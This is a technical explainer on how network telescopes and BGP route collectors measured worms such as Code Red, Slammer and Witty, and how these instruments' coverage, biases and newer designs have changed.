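Counting addresses can also overstate the number of infected machines. Between 2 and 16 August the telescope recorded the worm coming from about two million addresses, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period, probably because many Internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time.

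To test this explanation, the researchers compared the total number of addresses in each small network that had sent the worm with the largest number that had done so within any two hours. The two counts were equal in some networks, which suggests fixed addresses. In many more, the total was far higher, by as much as fifteen times. Moore and colleagues conclude that addresses are not an accurate measure of a worm's spread over more than 24 hours. Counting addresses can also underestimate the spread, because an office of infected computers behind one shared address counts as a single machine. The researchers could not work out how large that error was.

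An unrelated worm called CodeRedII began to use the same flaw on 4 August, but the rate of probes reaching the telescope did not change. CodeRedII sent only one probe in eight to a random address and aimed the rest at addresses in the infected machine's own /8 or /16. It infected the same kinds of machine as Code Red, and packet headers alone were not enough to distinguish the two worms. But CodeRedII was more dangerous because it left a back door that let anyone take control of the machine.

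### Why Slammer was faster

Code Red attacked over TCP and spent most of its time waiting for replies, which most addresses never send. An infected machine sent 11 probes a second from 100 threads, so each thread sent only one about every nine seconds. Delay limited the worm's speed, so a faster Internet connection would hardly have made it spread faster.

Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and could infect a machine with a single UDP packet to port 1434. The worm was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the packet headers. Because it did not have to wait for replies, its speed depended on bandwidth. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that an infected machine with a 100-megabit connection could in principle have sent more than 30,000 packets a second.

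The same researchers' preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. It puts Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes. After roughly three minutes, Slammer was sending more than 55 million probes a second across the Internet. Growth then slowed because copies of the worm were competing for bandwidth.

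Both doubling times are probably somewhat too long. The report's 8.5 seconds comes from an estimate that each infected machine initially found about seven victims a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. But those victims start scanning too, so in the logistic model the infected population grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in that time and doubles in about 6 seconds. Code Red's 37 minutes is likewise the time each machine took to find one victim at 1.6 an hour, the rate that fitted its growth curve. At that rate, the model gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. The correction shortens both times by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

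Slammer carried no code to damage files, but its traffic overloaded networks, crashed some routers and switches, and disrupted Internet routing. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals.

### What the monitors could measure

No monitor at the time had a complete view of Slammer, so Moore and colleagues pooled packet recordings and firewall logs from several sites. Some of these sites were on networks in normal use, but Slammer's packets were distinctive enough to pick out from other traffic. Together the data, some of it sampled, was equivalent to monitoring about 262,000 addresses, or one in every 2^14.

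The worm's author had also made mistakes in the random-number generator. The intended formula multiplies the previous number by 214,013, adds 2,531,011, and keeps the lowest 32 bits. Slammer added the wrong number, and a second mistake let leftover data from the machine's memory alter that number further. The number added was always a multiple of four, so the last two bits of the generated number never changed. Those bits fell in the first part of the target address, so a copy that started with an address beginning with 10, for example, could only probe addresses beginning with 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. A copy's range could be even smaller, depending on its seed and the leftover data.

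Many copies of Slammer therefore never probed any monitored address, however long they ran. A large telescope would eventually record nearly every machine infected with Code Red, but to do the same for Slammer, the researchers would have needed monitors in every cycle of addresses that the faulty generator could produce.

The researchers could still measure Slammer's total scanning rate, even though they could not list the senders. Each copy of the worm seeded its random number generator with the number of milliseconds since its machine had started, so the seeds varied widely. Across tens of thousands of copies, every address was about equally likely to receive a probe, so the researchers could estimate the total by scaling up the telescopes' packet counts.

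The monitors recorded 74,856 distinct infected addresses in the first 30 minutes. Moore and colleagues say the true number was "undoubtedly larger". They also report that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. That figure is an inference from the scanning rate, since nobody had a census of vulnerable machines. It is plausible because ten minutes at 55 million probes a second comes to 33 billion probes, or nearly eight for every IPv4 address.

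A University of Wisconsin laboratory made the best record of the early growth by logging every packet sent to an otherwise unused network. Its data collection failed temporarily about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, when the worm was close to its full scanning rate. The other recordings were too coarse to show what happened from second to second.

The Wisconsin record may also be too low. Wei and Mirkovic (2008), in *Correcting Congestion-Based Error in Network Telescope's Observations of Worm Dynamics*, point out that its curve, scaled up to the whole Internet, peaks at 80 million packets a second. They calculate that at that rate, the traffic reaching the telescope would have exactly filled a one-gigabit link, so the link's capacity may have limited the recorded peak. But they assume that the telescope covered a /8, while the 2003 article reports that all the monitors together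 covered far less. The match with a common link speed may therefore be a coincidence.

### What operators did on the night

Researchers reconstructed Slammer's growth curve afterwards from the recordings they had collected. No operator could watch it while the worm was spreading, because most of the infections had happened before anyone could have compared two sites' logs. Code Red had spread slowly enough for the UCSD team to notice the influx of probes and step up their monitoring during the outbreak.

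*New worm / port 1434?* (2003), a message to the North American network operators' mailing list, gives an idea of what a single operator could see. Josh Richards, who worked for a hosting company in California, wrote that a customer's traffic had jumped from about 0.25 to 70 megabits per second, all of it going to port 1434 at seemingly random addresses. He disconnected the customer, guessed that someone was preparing a flooding attack, and asked whether others were seeing the same. He sent the message at 00:21 California time, almost three hours after the worm appeared. He also thought a suspicious packet he had noticed just before the burst might have triggered it, but the packet turned out to come from one of the customer's own applications.

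Many operators were quicker and were blocking UDP packets to port 1434 within an hour. Slammer was well suited to filtering because its packets were easy to identify and little important traffic used that port. If the worm had used port 80, a filter would also have blocked web traffic and could have done more harm than the worm.

The filters reduced the load on the network but did not limit the number of infections, because even the earliest went in long after Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues note that the worm's continued scanning helped investigators. If it had stopped after ten minutes, they might have needed hours or days to find out what had happened, and the owners of many infected machines might never have known about the infection.

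Operators were also still looking for data two days after the outbreak, when Chris Wedgwood's post *UDP/1434* (2003) asked the same mailing list for raw logs. He had logged 26,000 packets himself and wanted to draw a graph, but his counts rose from zero to their plateau in less than a minute, so there was almost no curve to draw. He hoped someone had been recording before the outbreak started.

Slammer continued to circulate for years. *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) reported that DShield, which collects firewall logs from volunteers, had recorded a sudden drop in Slammer traffic around March 9 and 10, 2011. Nobody knew why, but guesses included the earthquake in Japan and Microsoft's monthly patches.

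### Reconstructing Witty from its random numbers

Nobody found the machine from which Slammer started, but telescope data led researchers to the probable source of Witty, a worm released on the evening of 19 March 2004, California time. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) worked out much of what the machines infected by Witty had done, including sending packets that never reached a telescope.

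Witty attacked security products from Internet Security Systems and infected about 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. When it spread, UCSD and Wisconsin were each monitoring a full /8, though Wisconsin kept only one packet in ten. Each copy of the worm seeded its random number generator with the time since the machine had started, sent 20,000 packets, and then tried to overwrite part of a randomly chosen disk. If the disk existed, the worm reseeded the generator before continuing.

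Its random-number generator used the correct version of the formula that Slammer's author had got wrong. Anyone who knows one number in the sequence can calculate all the numbers before and after it. The worm never sent a whole number, but a single packet contained enough to recover one:

1. The first half of the target address was the top 16 bits of one number in the sequence. The second half came from the next number, and the port from the one after that.
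2. The other 16 bits of the first number could have any of 65,536 values. The researchers tried them all.
3. In their tests, only one value ever led to the next two numbers as they appeared in the packet. That gave them the complete number, and with it the generator's position in the sequence.

Each packet used four numbers from the generator. If two packets from the same machine reached the telescope one second apart, and the generator had advanced by 40,000 numbers in between, the machine had sent 10,000 packets in that second, or about 86 megabits at the average packet size. Kumar and colleagues found that roughly half the infected machines had 100-megabit connections and a quarter had 10-megabit ones.

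Researchers could then compare the number of packets a machine had sent with the number that reached the UCSD telescope. Even for the best-connected machines, nearly 30% of the expected packets were missing. The telescope's own 100-megabit link had been full since about 800 seconds into the outbreak. Packet counts alone would have shown that the link was full, but not how many packets were missing.

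When a worm is congesting the Internet, an estimate of how fast infected machines' packets are getting through depends heavily on where the telescope is. The researchers compared the two telescopes' estimates for 900 Internet domains with fast senders. After they corrected for the telescopes' own losses, the estimates agreed within 5% for only 29 domains. The UCSD telescope, which was connected to a separate high-speed research network, lost fewer packets from universities, while the Wisconsin telescope had better reception from commercial networks.

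Wei and Mirkovic later corrected the UCSD data without using the worm's code. They assumed that machines seen in the first 400 seconds, before congestion set in, kept scanning at the same speed, so they counted any later fall in packets from those machines as loss. For machines infected later, they used the loss rate of an early machine on the same route, identified with RouteViews data, or the average loss rate if there was no such machine. They estimated that Witty was scanning at 10 million packets a second at the end of 75 minutes, whereas multiplying the telescope's rate by 256 gives 3 million. Kumar and colleagues estimated about 4 million, but they corrected only for losses on the telescope's saturated link.

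The number of infected machines barely rose, from 11,326 to 11,516. A machine counts as infected if just one of its packets gets through, so congestion affects this figure much less. The figure does leave out machines that never had the chance to send much. Mikko's *Witty once more* (2004), a note from the security company F-Secure, argues that a count of 12,000 was too low because the worm wrecked many machines almost at once and others were behind firewalls that blocked their outgoing packets.

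Kumar and colleagues then recovered seeds. Each seed was a clock reading that showed when the machine had last started. Of 784 machines, 47% had been running for less than five days. The researchers also counted the disks on 100 machines by checking which attempts to open a disk had led to a new seed, and found that just over half had only one.

The reconstruction also revealed one source that sent valid Witty packets but didn't follow the worm's number sequence. The second half of each address it targeted repeated the first, and its packets were all the same size. It appeared near the start of the outbreak but not before. Kumar and colleagues concluded that this machine was very probably "Patient Zero", running a separate and badly tested program that the attacker had used to launch the worm. They gave its address, which belonged to a European Internet provider, to law enforcement.

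A second finding about the start is more doubtful. In the first ten seconds, 110 machines from one US military installation appeared at the telescope. Kumar and colleagues reasoned that random scanning could not have found so many so quickly. They inferred that the attacker had started from a list of vulnerable machines, and speculated that he or she had inside knowledge of Internet Security Systems. Errata Security's *Witty Worm* (2014) gives a different explanation. Some of the vulnerable products monitored all the traffic to a large block of addresses, and a packet to any address in the block could infect them. The Army would have had many such sensors, and random scanning would have reached them almost immediately.

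Errata Security bases this on leftover bytes in the packets. The launch program sent packets of 647 bytes, but the worm never sent fewer than 768, so a machine infected by the launch program filled at least 121 bytes with whatever was in its memory. The machines it infected then passed on the same bytes. If the program had infected a list of a hundred machines, there should have been about a hundred different sets of leftover bytes, but Errata Security found two.

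Kumar and colleagues had rejected the idea that the machines were sensors, because many of them began scanning before the worm had sent any packet to their /16. That argument is weaker if, as Errata Security reports, the Army used addresses from this installation to manage sensors at other bases, since those sensors would have been monitoring other address blocks. The estimate of how much address space the Army monitored is only a guess, but the leftover bytes are direct evidence of which machine infected which, and they make a long target list unlikely. Errata Security does accept the identification of Patient Zero.

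This kind of reconstruction is possible only if analysts have a copy of the worm's code and the worm uses a simple random-number generator. A strong cryptographic generator would largely prevent it, although Kumar and colleagues thought most worm writers had little reason to go to the trouble of using one. They describe the analysis as labour-intensive and partly a matter of luck, and they published it about a year and a half after the outbreak.

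## What telescopes miss, and how they have changed

Code Red, Slammer and Witty all generated their target addresses with random-number formulas, so some of their probes went to unused addresses. A worm with better information about its victims would send fewer probes to unused addresses, or none. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) analysed several such worms in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, a few months before Slammer appeared.

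### Worms that know where to go

A worm that starts from a prepared list of targets sends nothing to a telescope until it has finished the list. Staniford and colleagues imagined lists of 10,000 to 50,000 machines, so thousands might be infected before the first packet arrived. The telescope's recording would lack the early packets that helped Kumar and colleagues find the machine where the Witty worm started. If the list included every vulnerable machine, the telescope would never receive anything from the worm.

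An outbreak can also appear to end when it hasn't. In another worm design, infected machines stop scanning after repeatedly reaching machines that already have the worm. Packet counts at the telescope would fall while the number of infected machines stayed the same, and an analyst could easily mistake the drop for a successful clean-up.

Other worms find new targets in the victim's files, which may contain email addresses or links to websites. The Morris worm of 1988 had to work this way because so few addresses were in use that random guesses would rarely have found a machine. Staniford and colleagues list five ways in which Nimda, a worm of September 2001, probably spread. Only two involved scanning for vulnerable machines, so a telescope would have missed infections by email attachment or through web pages. A worm could also spread without seeking out targets, by passing from a web server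 to visitors' browsers and from there to the next server they visit. Its traffic would look like ordinary browsing, except for somewhat larger transfers.

Worms can spread in a similar way through software registries. In September 2025 a worm spread through npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download shared code packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of packages they maintained, which other people then installed. Each copy travelled as a normal upload or download. Developers' machines look up the registry by name and don't guess addresses, so even a telescope covering half of IPv4 would not have recorded the worm's spread.

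### Worms that prefer their neighbours

CodeRedII mostly probed addresses near the infected machine. According to Staniford and colleagues, three probes in eight went to the machine's own /16, half to its own /8, and one in eight to the whole Internet. The waiting times below, for a telescope covering a single /16, follow from these proportions and assume 10 probes a second.

| Infected machine | Chance that a probe hits the telescope | Size of telescope with the same chance under uniform scanning | Mean wait for first packet |
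|---|---|---|---|
| Any machine, uniform scanning | 1 in 65,536 | /16 | 1.8 hours |
| CodeRedII, in a different /8 | 1 in 524,288 | /19 | 14.6 hours |
| CodeRedII, in the same /8 but another /16 | about 1 in 512 | /9 | 51 seconds |

An analyst who multiplied the packet count by 65,536 would underestimate the probes from distant machines by a factor of eight and overestimate those from machines in the telescope's own /8 by a factor of 128. The right correction depends on how many infected machines are in that /8. Staniford and colleagues note that local scanning makes a worm much harder to model, because the model has to include where the vulnerable machines are.

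### What a silent address cannot record

The UCSD researchers could not separate Code Red from CodeRedII because their telescope never replied to the machines that contacted it, so it recorded only their requests to open a connection. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Staniford and colleagues could tell the worms apart by the web addresses that infected machines requested. Over several months they identified 139,000 machines with Code Red, 125,000 with CodeRedII and 63,000 with Nimda. About 1,000 machines had all three.

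Some newer telescopes answer the opening request of a TCP connection and record what arrives next. *Revealing Informed Scanners by Colocating Reactive and Passive Telescopes* reports that these reactive telescopes have exposed two-phase scanners, which first find the addresses that answer and then return to them. A passive telescope records only the first visit. The study also runs both kinds of telescope side by side and identifies attackers that seem to know in advance which machines are live. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) uses an answering telescope to study attacks on server-side web software. Those attacks arrive inside web requests, which a silent address would not normally receive.

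### Finding the sensors

Telescopes work best when attackers don't know where they are or don't care. In 2005, Bethencourt et al. and Shinoda et al. separately showed that published data can reveal a telescope's location. If a project publishes the number of probes it receives on each port, anyone can send a distinctive burst of packets to a range of addresses and look for it in the next report. If the burst appears, the range contains a sensor, and further bursts can narrow down its position. An attacker can then leave the sensor out of scans or send it false traffic.

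The UCSD telescope's prefixes are widely known among researchers, and some senders may avoid them. Degen, Kempen and colleagues compared three telescopes in April 2025 for *Through a Smaller Lens*. UCSD blocks received packets from at least 19.9% fewer senders than blocks of the same size in the other two. Avoidance could explain the gap with the telescope run by the Dutch research network SURF, which is new and little known. Publicity may not be the only reason, though, because the telescope run by Merit Network in Michigan has an archive going back to 2005 and its figures are almost identical to SURF's.

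Evidence of false traffic is more direct. Degen and colleagues had to remove two large bursts of packets with forged source addresses that somebody had sent to the UCSD telescope itself. At its peak, one burst raised the number of apparent senders to 79 times the average. The researchers found no comparable bursts at the smaller telescopes.

### Fewer unused addresses

In 2019 the non-profit organisation that manages the amateur radio addresses sold a quarter of the UCSD telescope's /8 to a cloud provider, according to CAIDA. The telescope now covers a /9 and a /10, which together are 1/341 of IPv4. CAIDA's web page about the telescope mentions the two smaller blocks but still gives their share as 1/256, the share of the original /8.

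Even 1/341 is slightly too high, because some of the remaining subnets have users. Degen and colleagues exclude these and count 10.9 million monitored addresses, about 1/394. An analyst who still multiplied packet counts by 256 would underestimate the total traffic by about a third.

The telescope's filters have not always been updated when the list of subnets in use changed. In mid-2023, researchers noticed unexpected traffic in some parts of the data and missing traffic in others. Since November 2023, CAIDA has updated the filters automatically twice a day.

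Surges in traffic cause other errors. For 23 minutes in February 2025, packets from the United States overwhelmed the recording system, and recorded traffic from other countries fell at the same time. CAIDA found that the system had probably been losing packets from those countries, and counted 166 similar events in 2024. Researchers who use background radiation to detect Internet outages could mistake such a loss for a disconnection. CAIDA plans to check its recordings against organisations that scan all of IPv4 on a known schedule. If some of their expected packets are missing, the telescope or the route to it may have failed.

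Merit reduced its telescope much further, from a /8 to the roughly 475,000 addresses it has used since 2018, as Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025) report in *Merit Network Telescope*. That is less than 3% of a /8, so the 96% reduction given by Degen and colleagues is much more plausible than the 60% given in *Merit Network Telescope*.

Ismail and colleagues found that Merit's traffic generally rose between 2006 and 2024, and that the largest increase in the number of spikes began in 2020. The number of packets grew faster than the volume of data, which suggests more scanning with small packets. Because a much smaller telescope recorded the later years, traffic per address must have grown far more than these totals. Degen and colleagues had more data from one week at Merit in 2025 than the study they were repeating had from a month in 2013.

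However, the archive has large gaps. Merit saves one file for every hour, and 28,549 files are missing between October 2005 and June 2025, roughly one in six. Ismail and colleagues report that 28% of the missing files are from 2012. They cover about 8,000 hours, which leaves only around a tenth of that year in the archive. The researchers haven't yet established why the files are missing. Comparisons of Merit's traffic before and after 2012 have to allow for these gaps as well as the smaller telescope.

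In the 2024 data, port 23, which belongs to the old remote-login protocol Telnet, received about four times as much traffic as any other port, but that result may already be out of date. GreyNoise, a security company with its own sensors, reports in *2026-01-14* (2026) that Telnet traffic fell on that date from about 74,000 sessions an hour to 11,000 within two hours, and stayed low. A security advisory followed six days later, and GreyNoise suspects the two events were connected.

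### What a smaller telescope still records

To find out how much a telescope loses when it shrinks, Degen and colleagues repeated parts of a 2015 study with data from 5 to 11 April 2025. For most comparisons, they used one randomly chosen hour from each day because the full recordings were too large to process.

| Telescope | Addresses monitored | Time to record 10% of autonomous systems | Senders per address per hour, typical /24 | Senders per address per hour, typical /16 |
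|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD | 10.9 million | 5 minutes | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Merit | 476,000 | 2 hours | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| SURF | 66,300 | 12 hours | 28.6 | 1.2 |

A /16 is 256 times as large as a /24, but at Merit and SURF it recorded only about 11 times as many senders. Many senders that reach one small block also reach the next, so each extra block adds fewer new ones. A small telescope can partly make up for its size by recording for longer.

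The researchers also chose one /16 block from each telescope and compared the senders that reached each block. On average, 37% of the senders they recorded in an hour had reached all three blocks. A sender choosing addresses at random would need to send about 74 packets a second to have a 95% chance of reaching all three within an hour. Many senders therefore still cover the address space broadly enough for telescopes to detect them, even though others have become more selective.

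Detecting flooding attacks requires a larger telescope. UCSD's /9 detected 95.4% of the victims that Merit's /14 detected in the same hour, while Merit detected only 13.2% of UCSD's. Merit's block was about 3% the size of UCSD's, so it still did better than its size would suggest. The number of victims also varied between equal-sized blocks within the UCSD telescope. Degen and colleagues suspect that attackers do not choose their forged addresses uniformly, which would affect estimates of attack size.

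### Sensors in several clouds

In April 2025, Kempen and colleagues ran a cloud telescope to test whether addresses rented from five providers could fill the gap. They compared it with the UCSD and SURF telescopes. Of the 941,000 scanners they identified, only 0.6% appeared at all three telescopes.

The two studies counted senders differently, which helps explain why this result seems to conflict with the 37% overlap in the other study. Degen and colleagues compared blocks of equal size and counted every sender. Kempen and colleagues counted a sender as scanning across addresses only if, within 15 minutes, it reached at least 25 addresses at UCSD or 10 of the 336 in the cloud. A sender picking addresses at random would need to send about 11 packets a second to meet the UCSD threshold and about 142,000 a second to meet the cloud one. Most random scanners are too slow for the cloud telescope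 to identify, so its small size accounts for part of the low overlap.

The roughly 6,850 scanners that only the cloud telescope identified are better evidence of selective targeting. Most of their scans reached at least ten cloud addresses. A random scanner fast enough to do that in 15 minutes would also have sent more than 300,000 packets to UCSD, so these scanners must have been aiming at cloud addresses or avoiding the UCSD telescope. They most often tried ports used for encrypted web services, whereas the scanners that only UCSD identified most often tried Telnet.

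Senders chose their targets by provider more than by location. Kempen and colleagues measured the similarity of two sites by dividing the number of senders seen at both by the number seen at either. Google's Frankfurt site scored 0.49 with Google's site in Tel Aviv and 0.30 with Amazon's in Frankfurt. A telescope that rents from one provider will therefore give a biased picture of scanning in the cloud.

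Rented addresses also receive some packets meant for the previous customer. Average traffic to the cloud telescope fell from about 1,000 to under 800 packets per address a day during the study, probably because this leftover traffic faded. CAIDA cites such contamination as a reason to keep traditional telescopes. The cloud telescope also detected only 109 victims of flooding attacks, compared with about 19,500 at SURF.

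Researchers can also look for background radiation at exchange points, where many networks hand traffic to each other, without needing to own the unused addresses. Griffioen, Kallitsis and colleagues call their version a "meta-telescope". Degen and colleagues caution that an exchange point carries only part of the traffic and that such a system may capture real users' packets by mistake.

### Holoscope

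*Holoscope* (Sordello, Mellia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines small blocks of unused addresses lent by different organisations. It is deployed at ten organisations, mainly universities and research networks in Italy and Brazil, with one sensor in a Microsoft data centre in the United States. Each sensor connects to a central server over an encrypted link but cannot contact other sensors directly, which limits the damage if an attacker takes over one. The basic software needs only about 200 megabytes of memory on each sensor.

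A typical /24 in the system recorded 37,000 to 48,000 senders a day, while the sensors together recorded 119,000. Even adjacent blocks shared only 85% to 91% of their most active senders, and the Italian sensors generally shared more than half of theirs. The totals exclude one Italian sensor that recorded 101,000 senders a day. Its addresses resemble the 192.168 range that home networks use internally, and it received unusually many replies from victims of flooding attacks, possibly because attackers had chosen similar false addresses.

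The preprint gives Holoscope's size as 3.8 million addresses, but the prefixes in its table add up to only about 11,500, less than a fifth of a /16. The smaller number matters for anyone using the system to estimate Internet-wide activity. The sender counts show the benefit of having address blocks in different places.

Holoscope can also switch addresses from silent to answering. In August 2025 the researchers did this for 16 addresses at each of two sites, using a program that completed TCP connections but offered no real service. Traffic rose from around 10,000 flows per address a day to a peak above 300,000, where a flow is a group of packets with the same source, destination, ports and protocol. One site received about twice as much traffic as the other despite having the same setup. Answering gives researchers more to study but also changes how senders behave, so the new traffic is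 not just a larger sample of what the silent addresses received.

Holoscope accommodates organisations' different rules by letting its operators configure each sensor separately. Some organisations permit only silent addresses, and members can limit or disable the copying of recordings to the central store, according to the later journal version by Sordello, Mellia and colleagues (2026).

### Drawing scanners out over IPv6

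Because random guesses almost never find anything in IPv6, scanners look for signs that a network is in use, such as a new route or a domain name. Bin Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, therefore built a telescope that advertised itself. They used a /32 belonging to an Internet provider in southern Asia and set up 27 prefixes inside it with different combinations of lures:

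- BGP announcements, which scanners can find through public route collectors;
- domain names that pointed to addresses in the telescope;
- certificates for encrypted websites, which appear in public logs;
- entries in public lists of active IPv6 addresses;
- programs that answered pings and connection attempts.

Between July 2023 and April 2024, the telescope received 654 million packets from about 259,000 addresses in 1,900 autonomous systems. But just two networks, one of Amazon's and a Chinese academic network, sent about 80% of the packets, and the academic network used only 46 addresses. The advertised prefixes received 98.4% of all packets. More than 90% of the traffic was pings, which check only whether a machine responds.

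The researchers also ran two passive IPv6 telescopes. A /48 in Ireland received 300,000 packets from 60 autonomous systems in 16 months. A /32 at an American university received 250 million from 507 autonomous systems in seven months, and its monthly average was more than half that of the telescope with lures. APNIC's summary of the study, *Unveiling IPv6 scanning dynamics* (2026), claims that both passive telescopes captured "orders of magnitude less" traffic, which is true only of the Irish one. Half of the university's block was in use, and the activity there may have attracted scanners to the unused half.

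The evidence for the effects of individual lures is more convincing. Bin Tanveer and colleagues estimated these effects by comparing each advertised prefix's traffic with a statistical forecast of what it would have received without advertising. The forecast used the prefix's own earlier traffic and that of unadvertised prefixes nearby. Prefixes with only a BGP announcement gained an average of about 3,900 packets a day. One that also had honeypots, entries in the address lists and website certificates gained about 224,000 a day. Adding lures to this prefix brought much more traffic but hardly changed the number of autonomous systems that sent it, so the same networks were probably scanning more heavily.

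Such a telescope has no equivalent of p, the fixed share of random probes expected to reach an IPv4 telescope. Its traffic depends on which lures the researchers choose and which sources the scanners consult, so no simple factor can scale its counts up to the whole IPv6 Internet.

Scanners also responded quickly to changes in routing. When the researchers withdrew the BGP announcements for two prefixes after four months, scanning there almost stopped within hours. Announcements for blocks smaller than a /48 reached only 5 of the 36 public route collectors they checked, compared with an average of 28 for the other prefixes. Most of these smaller blocks gained about one scanning autonomous system a day.

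## How route collectors record instability

Bin Tanveer and colleagues could check how far their IPv6 announcements had spread because public route collectors publish what they receive. Researchers use the same archives to look for routing disturbances, but the archives also contain the effects of faults in the collectors' own connections. In 2001, those effects made the Nimda worm appear to disrupt routing more than it did.

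### From a volunteer's router to the archive

When a volunteer's router connects to a collector, it first sends its entire routing table and then only changes, as Cheng, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Longitudinal Study of BGP Monitor Session Failures*. By default, each side also sends a short keepalive message every 60 seconds to show that the connection still works. If 180 seconds pass without one, the session ends. The two machines then start a new session, and the router sends its whole table again.

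Many collectors are at exchange points and connect directly to the routers of networks there. Multi-hop collectors hold sessions with distant routers, so the BGP messages cross other networks on the way. RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates Internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, runs both kinds for its Routing Information Service (RIS).

RIS stores the messages in MRT, a standard file format, according to RIPE NCC's *Route Collection Raw Data*. A dump file holds the state of the routing tables at one moment, and an update file holds all the changes during an interval. RIS creates a dump every eight hours and an update file every five minutes. To find out which route a network was using at 10:07, a researcher would load the last dump before that time and apply the updates in order up to 10:07. RouteViews, according to Cheng and colleagues, makes a dump every two hours and an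 update file every 15 minutes.

A file isn't complete until its interval ends, so an event can be 15 minutes old before it appears in a RouteViews file. Both projects therefore also offer live feeds. *The RouteViews Project: Update* (Conway, 2026) reports that RouteViews distributes its feed through Kafka, software that lets many programs read the same stream of data. Users of the RIPE NCC feed can filter it to receive only the messages they need.

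### One update, field by field

In slides about the Nimda worm, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2002), in *Observation and Analysis of BGP Behavior Under Stress*, reproduce a series of records that one router sent about one prefix. The first record contains these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | t1 | When the message arrived (the slides use labels instead of clock times) |
| Type | A | An announcement; W would mean a withdrawal |
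| Prefix | 200.16.216.0/24 | The 256 addresses that the route leads to |
| AS path | 3549 701 12956 4926 | The networks along the route, from the volunteer's network (3549) to the one that first announced the prefix (4926) |
| Communities | 3549:2256 3549:30840 | Labels that operators attach to routes, with meanings they choose themselves |

Five more records follow:

1. At t2 the router withdraws the route.
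2. At t3 it announces a longer path, 3549 6453 8297 12956 4926.
3. At t4 it sends the same announcement again.
4. At t5 it returns to the original path. It sends no withdrawal for the longer one, because a new announcement automatically replaces the old one.
5. At t6 it announces the same path with a different community label.

Only the messages at t2, t3 and t5 changed which networks would carry packets to the prefix, so counting messages would give six events instead of three. The message at t1 reflected no change, because the session had just restarted and the router was resending its whole table. The announcement at t4 contained nothing new, and the one at t6 changed only a label.

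### What the session leaves out

A router normally passes on only the route it has chosen for each prefix. In *How bgproutes.io supports latest technologies such as RPKI ROV, ASPA, and BMP*, Holterbach, Alfroy and Pelsser give the example of a network that receives 1.4 million routes from each of two providers and another 210,000 through an exchange point. Its router holds about 3 million routes but sends a collector only 1.4 million. The rest are alternatives that the router would use if its first choice failed. They could also include a hijacked route that the router rejected, and the collector would have no record of it.

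A router that uses the BGP Monitoring Protocol (BMP) can report every route its neighbours have sent, before it filters them and chooses between them. One South African network, Edge-connect, uses BMP to share the routes it receives from 465 neighbours. RouteViews also uses BMP, but to carry messages from its collectors to the live feed. The volunteers' routers still send those collectors only the routes they have chosen, so this use of BMP does not reveal the alternatives.

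A local event can also go unrecorded for other reasons. If a cable to one building at the example university fails, the university keeps announcing its /16 and no other network receives an update. If the hosting company announces the university's whole /16 instead of the hospital's /24, nearby routers may choose the false route while distant ones keep the real one. The collectors receive the false route only if one of the nearby routers is a vantage point or passes the route to one.

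Links between peers are especially hard to detect. Peers normally pass each other's routes on only to customers, so a link between two peers appears in a collector's data only if a volunteer network is one of the two or a direct or indirect customer of one of them.

### Four collections compared

Researchers use the RouteViews and RIS collections most. Packet Clearing House (PCH), a non-profit that supports exchange points, also publishes routing data, but PCH cautions in *BGP Routing Data* that the data cannot reflect every network at an exchange. University of Strasbourg researchers launched bgproutes.io around late 2024. It has its own volunteers and also combines data from the older projects.

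| System | Coverage | Table snapshots | Updates | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteViews | More than 40 collectors; full tables from 277 autonomous systems | Every 2 hours | 15-minute files and a live feed | Archive from 1997 |
| RIS | 1,526 vantage points in May 2023 | Every 8 hours, with an hourly version | 5-minute files and a live feed | Archive from 1999 |
| PCH | Collectors at more than 225 exchange points | Daily | 1-minute files | Archive from 1997 |
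| bgproutes.io | About 100 networks of its own; over 5,000 vantage points in all | Through a query service | Through a query service | Lower priority than coverage |

The hourly snapshots come from RIPE NCC's *Per-RRC BGP dump files*. APNIC's *bgproutes.io* (2026), written by a member of the project, explains that RouteViews and RIS keep costs down by prioritizing long-term storage over coverage. The bgproutes.io system prioritizes coverage because it is mainly for real-time and short-term monitoring. A researcher studying Slammer needs the RouteViews or RIS archives.

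Published counts of vantage points differ widely. *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (Alfroy, Holterbach and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,597 in May 2023, with 1,526 at RIS and 1,071 at RouteViews. The bgproutes.io slides by Holterbach, Alfroy and Pelsser, who all worked on that paper, give about 1,500 for the two projects together. Both sources define a vantage point as a BGP router that exports its routes to a collector. The slides do not explain the lower number. It may come from counting routers with several sessions only once, but it is also close to the 2023 figure for RIS alone.

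The figure of over 5,000 covers bgproutes.io's own vantage points and those from RIS, RouteViews, PCH and BGPWatch. It also seems to count a router that uses BMP once for each neighbour whose routes it reports. In March 2026, ten networks using BMP accounted for more than 300 vantage points.

All these totals are much larger than the number of networks that take part. According to APNIC, RouteViews receives full tables over 883 sessions from only 277 autonomous systems. Alfroy and colleagues found that roughly 960 of the Internet's 74,000 autonomous systems, or 1.3%, had a vantage point at RIS or RouteViews. Among networks that carry traffic for at least one customer, the share was 8.4%. Only 32% of the vantage points sent routes for nearly all prefixes.

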